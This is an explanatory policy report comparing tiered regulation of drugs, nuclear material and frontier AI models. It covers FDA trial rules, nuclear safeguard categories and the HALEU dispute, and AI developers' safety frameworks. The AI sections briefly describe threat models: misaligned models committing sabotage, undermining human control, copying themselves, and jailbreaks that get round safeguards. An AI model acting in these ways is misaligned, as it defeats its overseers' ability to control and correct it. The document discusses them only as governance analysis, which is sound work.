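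These changes address the delays in the Makena case fairly directly, but they do not change the default. An American drug with accelerated approval stays on sale until the FDA acts, whereas a European conditional authorisation or a Japanese time-limited one expires unless the company applies again. An expiry date is useful when a regulator is short of staff or reluctant to take a drug from patients who believe in it. It also risks the loss of a useful drug because a small company could not afford the follow-up trial.

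### One main trial instead of two

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful main trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and the head of its biologics centre, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" would be the new default. This would apply even to treatments for common diseases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). That evidence might be laboratory work on how the drug acts, results from a related disease or data on similar drugs.

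Prasad and Makary concede the statistical case for two trials. By the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help in one trial and about a 0.06% chance of appearing to help in two. They reply that this advantage matters most when companies test substances with little promise, and that companies now know much more about how a drug works before the main trial. They also argue that a second trial doesn't help if both trials use a poor comparison treatment or measure the wrong thing.

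Whether they are right depends a good deal on what share of the drugs entering the main trial work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. One trial passes 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of those that pass are useless. Two trials pass 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless one. If 500 of the 1,000 work, less than 3% of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless, and a second trial looks much less valuable. Confirmatory evidence is supposed to raise the share of working drugs entering the trial, and it may do so, but the heart-rhythm drugs also had a convincing mechanism. Prasad and Makary partly allow for this by saying that the FDA may still require a second trial if a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial measures only a surrogate or short-term outcome.

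The new policy is less of a change than it may appear, because Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and single trials already supported most cancer approvals. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug was one. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but only if the result is "exceptionally compelling". *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (Clinical Supply Leader) reports that in September 2026 the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

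Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials also objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. The policy first appeared as an article in a medical journal. The draft guidance that followed in June describes two versions of the one-trial route: a sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence, or a highly persuasive trial with supporting evidence from early phases. The guidance will not bind the agency even when final.

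The FDA's leadership has also changed. Makary resigned in May, and RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reported a partial retreat by his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas. Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). Clinical Supply Leader reported that the one-trial default was still in place that week. But companies planning a trial that will take years can't be sure it will last.

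### Treatments for a handful of patients

Some genetic diseases are so rare that doctors can't run even one ordinary trial, with patients assigned at random to treatment or placebo. In 2025, for example, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy they had designed for his own mutation.

The FDA responded in two ways that year. In September it published evidence principles for very rare genetic diseases. Under these principles, one trial, possibly without a control group, could suffice if there was strong supporting evidence. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reported that Paul Kim, an adviser at the National Organization for Rare Disorders, called the principles "merely a restatement of current agency practice". In November Makary and Prasad proposed the "plausible mechanism" pathway, which the agency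 set out in draft guidance in February 2026.

Under this framework, a company must identify a specific abnormality clearly connected to the disease and develop a therapy that acts directly on it, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). It would then show that the therapy had reached its target and that patients did better than expected from the known course of the disease. That comparison is fairly convincing when untreated patients always decline, but much less so when some improve without treatment. The framework changes the evidence that the FDA may accept as meeting the legal standards for approval. The standards themselves still apply, and the FDA has not created a new kind of approval, as McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* explains.

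### Drug rules and containment rules

Public bodies do most of the ranking of microbes, but a drug company has to produce the evidence itself, and the FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous. The company that stands to profit therefore pays for the trials, and Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single main trial. The party with the most to gain also usually runs the trials. An old drug whose patent has expired may never be tested for a new use, because no company would recover the cost.

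Biosafety levels depend on the danger of the work, regardless of its value. Drug regulators also weigh benefit, so they can approve a cancer drug that occasionally kills patients and refuse a harmless pill that does nothing. They can do this partly because the benefit and most of the harm fall on the same person, who can decide with a doctor whether to take the risk. Most drug restrictions protect the person who takes the drug, while the walls and airlocks of a BSL-4 laboratory also protect people who never agreed to the work.

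Thalidomide is a partial exception, since its restrictions protect a foetus. Antibiotics are a harder case because each course helps the patient but can encourage resistant bacteria that infect other people. Approval based on the patient's benefits and risks does little to limit this harm. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" face a similar difficulty, since a model that is useful to its user may be dangerous to somebody else.

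## The rules for nuclear material

Unlike most drug restrictions, nuclear restrictions mainly protect people other than the user. Regulators mainly fear that somebody could steal nuclear material and build a bomb. They therefore grade the material by how useful it would be to a thief, and the grade determines how heavily its holder must guard it.

### What regulators grade

The grade depends partly on the element and, for uranium, on its enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type of atom that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors, and enrichment raises that share. Ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026). Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched. Gram for gram, the rules are stricter for plutonium and for uranium-233, which reactors can make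 from thorium.

The rules also consider quantity, since a few grams in a university laboratory are of little use to a bomb-maker, and how hard the material is to handle. Fuel that has been inside a reactor gives off intense radiation, which endangers workers but also makes the fuel harder to steal. The international rules therefore allow some irradiated fuel to drop a category if an unshielded person one metre away would receive more than one gray (a unit of radiation dose) per hour. Without treatment, four or five hours at that rate would kill about half of the people exposed. This protection against theft weakens over the years as the fuel becomes less radioactive.

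### The international table

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in March 1980, sorts material into three categories, with Category I the most sensitive. NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduces its table. The thresholds for unirradiated material are:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
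|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g but under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g but under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg but under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | None | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg but under 10 kg |
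| Uranium-235, enriched above natural but less than 10% | None | None | At least 10 kg |

The weights for uranium-235 refer to that isotope alone. About 50 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20% contains 10 kg of it, as does 200 kg enriched to 5%. The table leaves out plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, which spacecraft use as a heat source. Holders of smaller amounts than the table covers should still follow "prudent management practice".

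The Convention's first annex, which NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* copies word for word, sets out the protection each category needs during storage in international transport. Category III material needs an area with controlled access. Category II material needs an area that is constantly watched by guards or electronic devices and has a physical barrier with few entrances, or an area with equivalent protection. Category I material needs the Category II protections, plus trustworthiness checks on everyone who enters and guards in close contact with forces that can respond to an attack.

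Before any shipment in the three categories, the sender, carrier and receiver must agree when and where responsibility for it will pass between them. Escorts must also watch a Category I shipment constantly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the Convention. An amendment in force since 2016 extends countries' duties to material they use and store at home, but leaves most of the details to them.

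### Adding up mixed material

A table with a separate row for each material has an obvious loophole. Somebody could hold 4.9 kg of highly enriched uranium-235 and 1.9 kg of plutonium and stay below both Category I lines. The American rules close it with a formula, which NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* sets out. The holder calculates

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium),

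counting only uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. A total of 5,000 or more is a "formula quantity" and falls in Category I. The factor of 2.5 comes from the ratio of the separate thresholds, 5 kg and 2 kg. The holding above scores 9,650, nearly twice the limit. Category II has its own version, with a factor of 2 and a line at 1,000, because its thresholds are 1 kg and 500 g.

Suppose a laboratory holds 3,000 g of highly enriched uranium-235 and 900 g of plutonium. Its total is 3,000 + (2.5 × 900) = 5,250, which puts it in Category I. With 700 g of plutonium, the total would be 4,750 and the laboratory would be in Category II. The two stocks differ by only 200 g, but the larger one requires a much more expensive guard force and exercises against mock attackers.

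A sharp limit like this gives holders a reason to stay just below it. That is useful if the laboratory gets rid of plutonium it does not need. The benefit is less clear if the laboratory splits the same stock between two buildings with lighter security, although a thief would then have to steal from both to get all of it. Regulators can limit such splitting by deciding which buildings count as one site.

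The 20% enrichment line has a similar effect. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 28 No. 17* describes reactor fuel that the American company Centrus makes for the US Department of Energy at 19.75% enrichment. The small gap leaves some room for error, but the figure was probably chosen because the line is at 20%.

### General and specific licences

The category determines the safeguards, but a holder also needs a licence to have the material. American rules provide two main kinds. The regulator issues a specific licence to a named applicant after reviewing its staff, premises and procedures. The regulations themselves grant a general licence to anyone who meets certain conditions, without an individual application.

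Spent reactor fuel can be stored under a general or a specific licence. A company licensed to run a nuclear power plant automatically has a general licence to store spent fuel there in approved casks (NRC, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). A separate storage site needs a specific licence, with its own detailed review.

General licences also cover everyday devices, such as exit signs lit by tritium and some factory gauges. The maker needs a specific licence and must show that people without radiation training can use the device safely. Much as with ibuprofen sold in supermarkets, the regulator examines the product closely so that it does not have to examine each user.

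The NRC may soon add another kind of licence. In May 2026 it proposed broad changes to how it licenses materials for industry, medicine and research, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes NRC Proposes Overhaul of Byproduct Materials Regulations* (2026) describes a licence that works through registration, although its holders would still face inspections comparable to those for specific licences.

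### Five categories of radioactive source

Hospitals and factories use many radioactive materials that nobody could turn into a nuclear bomb, such as cobalt-60 for treating cancer. These can still injure or kill people who handle them unprotected, and a criminal could spread them deliberately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, therefore ranks radioactive sources on a separate scale from 1 to 5.

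The scale compares a source's activity, *A*, with a danger value, *D*, for the same radioactive substance. Activity is the number of atoms that decay each second. *D* is the activity that could cause death or a permanent, serious injury if nobody kept the source under control. The ratio *A*/*D* gives the category:

| Category | *A*/*D* | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Large irradiators and some cancer-treatment machines |
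| 2 | At least 10 but less than 1,000 | Cameras that check welds with gamma rays |
| 3 | At least 1 but less than 10 | Some high-activity industrial gauges |
| 4 | At least 0.01 but less than 1 | Lower-activity gauges |
| 5 | Less than 0.01, but above the exemption level | Small sources in testing instruments |

The danger value for iridium-192, which many weld-inspection cameras use, is 0.08 terabecquerels. A camera with a new source of 4 terabecquerels has a ratio of 50, which puts it in Category 2. Iridium-192 loses half its activity about every 74 days, so after six months the ratio is below 10 and the source moves to Category 3 without any decision by a regulator.

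Dividing by *D* puts very different substances on one scale, which a limit in terabecquerels alone could not do, and makes it easy to add up the sources in one room. But a buyer might collect a Category 2 quantity through several smaller purchases. US government investigators have tested this weakness by posing as buyers.

American security rules concentrate on Categories 1 and 2, and these rules are also under review. The NRC proposed changes to them in April 2026 in *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2*. Another proposal would exempt large components and material stored in robust structures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs*. This is presumably because a thief can't easily carry them away.

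### The dispute over the 20% line

Many companies that design small or advanced reactors want to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%. Depending on the design, it can allow a smaller reactor core or longer operation between refuellings. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded two companies $900 million each to develop domestic HALEU production. The Arms Control Association notes that future demand is still uncertain because many of the reactors exist only as plans and applications.

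HALEU is below the 20% line, so no amount of it can reach Category I. At 19% enrichment, ten kilograms of uranium-235 and ten tonnes both fall in Category II. This probably mattered little when most users were research reactors. But Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, notes that most of the new projects he considers would need between hundreds of kilograms and tens of tonnes.

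In June 2024, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists and four other specialists challenged the line in the journal *Science*. They argued that some HALEU could be used directly in a weapon and that many proposed reactors would hold enough of it to be a serious security risk. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science* (2024), they suggested limiting power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12% enrichment or, if reactors kept using higher enrichments, guarding the fuel as heavily as highly enriched uranium and plutonium. They also asked for a new review by experts at the US weapons laboratories.

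The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It said the technical obstacles to making a weapon were much greater than the article implied, and perhaps insurmountable for some fuels. It also objected that the United States should not change an international threshold alone, and that the proposed review seemed to have a predetermined conclusion.

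The record of research reactors is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence about a world in which many commercial sites hold tonnes of the fuel. The objection to acting alone is stronger, at least against a new American definition of weapons-usable uranium, because other countries might ignore the definition and foreign buyers could turn to other suppliers. The objection is weaker against tighter security at American sites, which needs no international agreement. The central question is how hard it would be to misuse the fuel, and outsiders cannot properly judge that because much of the evidence is secret.

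The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, replied officially in January 2025. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) neither accepted nor rejected the article's conclusion. She wrote that the risk depends on reactor type and fuel form as well as enrichment and quantity. The agency had regularly evaluated HALEU, mostly in classified reports, and was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. No public version of the study seems to have appeared since.

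The NRC has kept its existing category thresholds. Its *Security & Safeguards of New Fuels* puts facilities with HALEU below 10% enrichment in Category III, and those with 10 kg or more of uranium-235 at 10 to 20% in Category II. But the agency has not relied on the categories alone. Reed's *Approach to Physical Security for Non-Power Reactor Applicants* (2023) describes how it could add security measures as conditions of an individual licence.

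Lyman's 2025 paper points to another possible solution, which is to define a Category I quantity for HALEU. This seems easier to defend than a general enrichment limit of 10 or 12%, because it could require the strongest protection for large stocks without affecting small research reactors. However, the public evidence may not be enough to determine what the quantity should be.

### The rewriting of American nuclear rules

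In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, but the order has not so far changed the material categories. The agency's June 2026 security proposal would change several definitions but not the thresholds between Categories I, II and III. In late August the eCFR, the online copy of federal regulations, still had the same formula and 5,000 g threshold.

The proposal would change the protection that each category requires. The NRC explains that its Category II rules date from 1979. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered extra security at fuel facilities with Category I and Category III material. It never developed new measures for Category II as a whole because the only holders of Category II quantities were then a few non-power reactors, which agreed to some additional security.

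HALEU would bring many more holders into that tier. Under the proposal, they would have to detect intruders promptly, delay anyone trying to steal material in bulk and have a substitute ready when security equipment fails. The NRC could also add or remove measures according to the risk at each site. Holders would have more freedom in how they meet these goals, which would make inspection harder, as with WHO's flexible laboratory rules.

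The proposal would relax some requirements for Category I. Guards would do fewer training exercises, and each shift would take part in a full mock attack only once every three years. Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC has separately proposed to drop its physical protection rules for Category III material in the many states that license such material themselves, leaving oversight to those states. If both proposals become final, the category boundaries will stay the same, but the rules for Category II will be closer to those for Category I and, in some states, further from those for Category III.

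The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the stronger protection for HALEU a "bright spot" but criticized the rest of the proposal. Its main complaint was that power plant owners could replace their own armed response forces with local police. A plant that relied only on outside forces would need the NRC's approval in advance. The agency expects all the proposed changes together to save industry and government between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings.

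Public comments closed on 27 July 2026, and there was no sign of a final security rule by late November. The first major change to reactor regulations under the order became final in October (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). It lets companies use evidence from government reactor demonstrations in their applications and does not concern the categories.

### Measuring material and testing drugs

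A laboratory can weigh a sample of uranium and measure its enrichment, and another laboratory should get nearly the same answer. Categorizing the sample doesn't require a trial. A drug company, by contrast, may spend ten years gathering evidence about one tablet and still miss a rare side effect. But experts can agree on exactly what a nuclear material is and still disagree about how dangerous it is, as the HALEU dispute shows.

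A holder can move to a lower hazard tier only by changing the material, for example by diluting highly enriched uranium, or by holding less of it. Regulators could change the thresholds between tiers if they learned that they had misjudged the danger, but that would affect every holder at once.

Nuclear licences also depend much more on who has the product and where. Once the FDA has approved a tablet, any US doctor can prescribe it, but a company that wants to handle uranium needs its own clearance even if another company already handles identical material. The NRC authorised a Centrus subsidiary to produce 600 kg of HALEU at Piketon, Ohio, then had to approve an amendment before the subsidiary could continue until the end of 2024. In July 2023 it approved another amendment for changes to the company's security plans.

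This takes time, but it lets the regulator check the guards and the building as well as the material. It is practical partly because relatively few sites hold large amounts of uranium or plutonium, and because each kilogram can be in only one place. Inspectors can look for missing material by comparing a holder's records with its stock. The same check would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

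Treating each site separately also gives companies a reason to plan before they are cleared. General Matter, a Californian company, applied in September 2026 to build an enrichment plant in Kentucky, and plans to amend the application in 2027 to include HALEU. The Arms Control Association reports that the company has already begun preparing the site for HALEU production. The company could lose money if the NRC refuses, but a half-prepared site may also make refusal more awkward.

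## The rules and proposals for AI models

In the United States and the European Union, a company needs a regulator's permission to enrich uranium or sell a new drug, but it can train and release an AI model without a licence. Governments have begun to impose duties on the developers of the largest models. However, developers wrote most of the tiers for themselves, beginning with Anthropic in 2023.

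### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the American biosafety levels. The ASLs covered only catastrophes, which the company defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by a model.

ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no such risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for the leading models of the day, including Anthropic's Claude 2. Such a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic set the threshold for self-copying at an overall success rate of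 50% on a list of test tasks.

These lines are capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic had to judge a model by what it could do after improvements, such as adding software tools, that cost up to 1% as much as the original training. The reason was presumably that users or thieves could make the same improvements.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, called the Security Standard in later versions of the policy, addressed the dangers of merely possessing a model, such as theft of its weights. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security that would probably stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights, and that states could not defeat without significant expense. Deployment measures, later called the Deployment Standard, addressed the dangers of use. Anthropic needed these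 in place before releasing an ASL-3 model. They included red-teaming, in which experts tried to provoke dangerous behaviour and had to find no risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place, but no regulator enforced this promise.

Anthropic pointed out that the comparison with biosafety is weak at the top level, because the highest biosafety level is for microbes that already exist, such as Marburg virus, while nobody had yet built an ASL-4 model. It therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write the tests for it before training a model at ASL-3.

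The policy also allowed a model to drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if the dangerous information became widely available elsewhere or if society's defences improved, much as vaccines probably help to keep whooping cough at BSL-2. But Anthropic could not lower the level just because another company's model was equally dangerous.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company changed the self-copying test from a trigger for ASL-3 to a "checkpoint" that prompted further evaluation. The company had decided that this level of ability did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

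In May 2025 Anthropic removed attacks by sophisticated insiders from the list of threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people an unguarded model. This is plausible, but Anthropic changed its own standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, whereas a drug company cannot change the FDA's standard when it applies for approval.

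### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic also stopped specifying a series of future levels. It had promised protection against theft by state hackers at higher levels, but now made this a recommendation for the whole industry.

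Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. That version took effect in July and has four thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks every frontier developer would need to do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
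| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Working in high-stakes settings where a misaligned model could commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models will not make a later catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely |
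| Automating research, for now AI research in particular | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of AI development, and get outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

"Misaligned" here means pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The stronger security is roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, and is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights.

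Anthropic has found the automated-research threshold hard to define and has revised it twice since February. It would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would also do so if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubled progress would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective in a year, not 18.

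*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A forecast can give earlier warning than a test, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic now relies mainly on publication instead of the promise to pause. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on risks that rivals create anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold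 and Anthropic has removed information that matters for judging the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

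Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic must then at least equal their precautions. Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably when delaying would be hardest.

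Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it has since taken some steps of this kind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that in November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can therefore slow down without having promised to, but it also decides when to resume.

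Anthropic still uses "ASL-3", one of its original levels, to describe the safeguards on existing models, but it no longer defines levels for future ones because it found lists of required controls "overly rigid". The WHO made a similar change to its laboratory manual in 2020, with a similar drawback for inspectors.

### The dispute over version 3

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, set out the case on both sides in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They argue that dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have been embarrassing and might have brought in regulators. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company believed its own warnings. Admitting to high risk in a report while announcing a release is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that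 other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Many people had understood the old promise as binding, and some accused Anthropic of making it sound stronger than it was. The promise had always included an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

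Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite partly by arguing that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

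Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the highest standards alone. RAND describes its top security level as "currently not possible". The company said that if one developer paused while others kept developing AI with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Williams and Freund also defend the change by pointing to an incentive in the old policy. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. This is a real problem, but it comes as much from letting Anthropic classify its own models as from the promise. A company that holds 2 kg of plutonium would also prefer to be in Category II, but the rules put it in Category I because of the quantity it holds.

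Williams and Freund were fairly negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That seems right, although it also means the old promise was worth less than it appeared. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports, and this objection is harder to answer.

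### The ratings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted similar policies after Anthropic did, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates a model High if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones.

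In biology, a High model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, the High level includes models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, and the Critical level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

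OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, and in the 2025 version of its framework it committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders decide.

Google DeepMind sets separate "critical capability levels" for each danger, the points at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and, in a more exploratory way, models that might undermine human control. DeepMind runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a level. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable,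 and an internal body reviews it before general release. The recommended security also rises with the danger. It is roughly RAND's level 2 for a model that significantly helps with cyberattacks and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research teams.

All these ratings measure how much a model adds to someone's abilities, so they depend on the baseline used. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model with what people could do using only the best AI of 2023, and OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Without a fixed date, each new model could look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and none might cross a threshold even after many small increases in danger.

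The ratings are also alike in that each developer decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and can later ask the Commission to reconsider. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, based on factors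 such as how many people use it.

Developers in this class do not need a licence, but they must test their models, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and tampering. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

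Computing power is fairly easy to measure, like the weight of uranium, and a developer whose model is above the law's threshold has to prove that the model does not belong in the class. Once the model is on the market, however, the Commission has to find a reason to act. A recall also does little about model weights that people have already downloaded.

### American rules

California and New York require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but neither state approves models. The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed agencies to create a secret process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the results determine whether a model counts as a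 "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other security officials, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", according to the order as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The government also helps to choose those partners. But the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

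The order therefore gives the government an early look at a model but no power to refuse it. It grades models only on their hacking ability, so a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be covered. The benchmarks are secret, which makes favouritism harder to detect because outsiders cannot check whether officials have treated two similar models alike. The secrecy does have a justification, since detailed tests of hacking ability could help hackers.

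The choice of partners raises the same concern. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* pointed out that the administration could influence which companies get early access to the strongest models. But an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the site that the order was an imperfect "step in the right direction".

In September 2026 the White House followed with the Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and not legally binding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for AI companies to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

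### Proposals for binding rules

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He favoured an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. He added that the most powerful systems might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules.

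Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework at the same time. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. They would also hire an independent evaluator with access to unredacted reports and their most capable models. To stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

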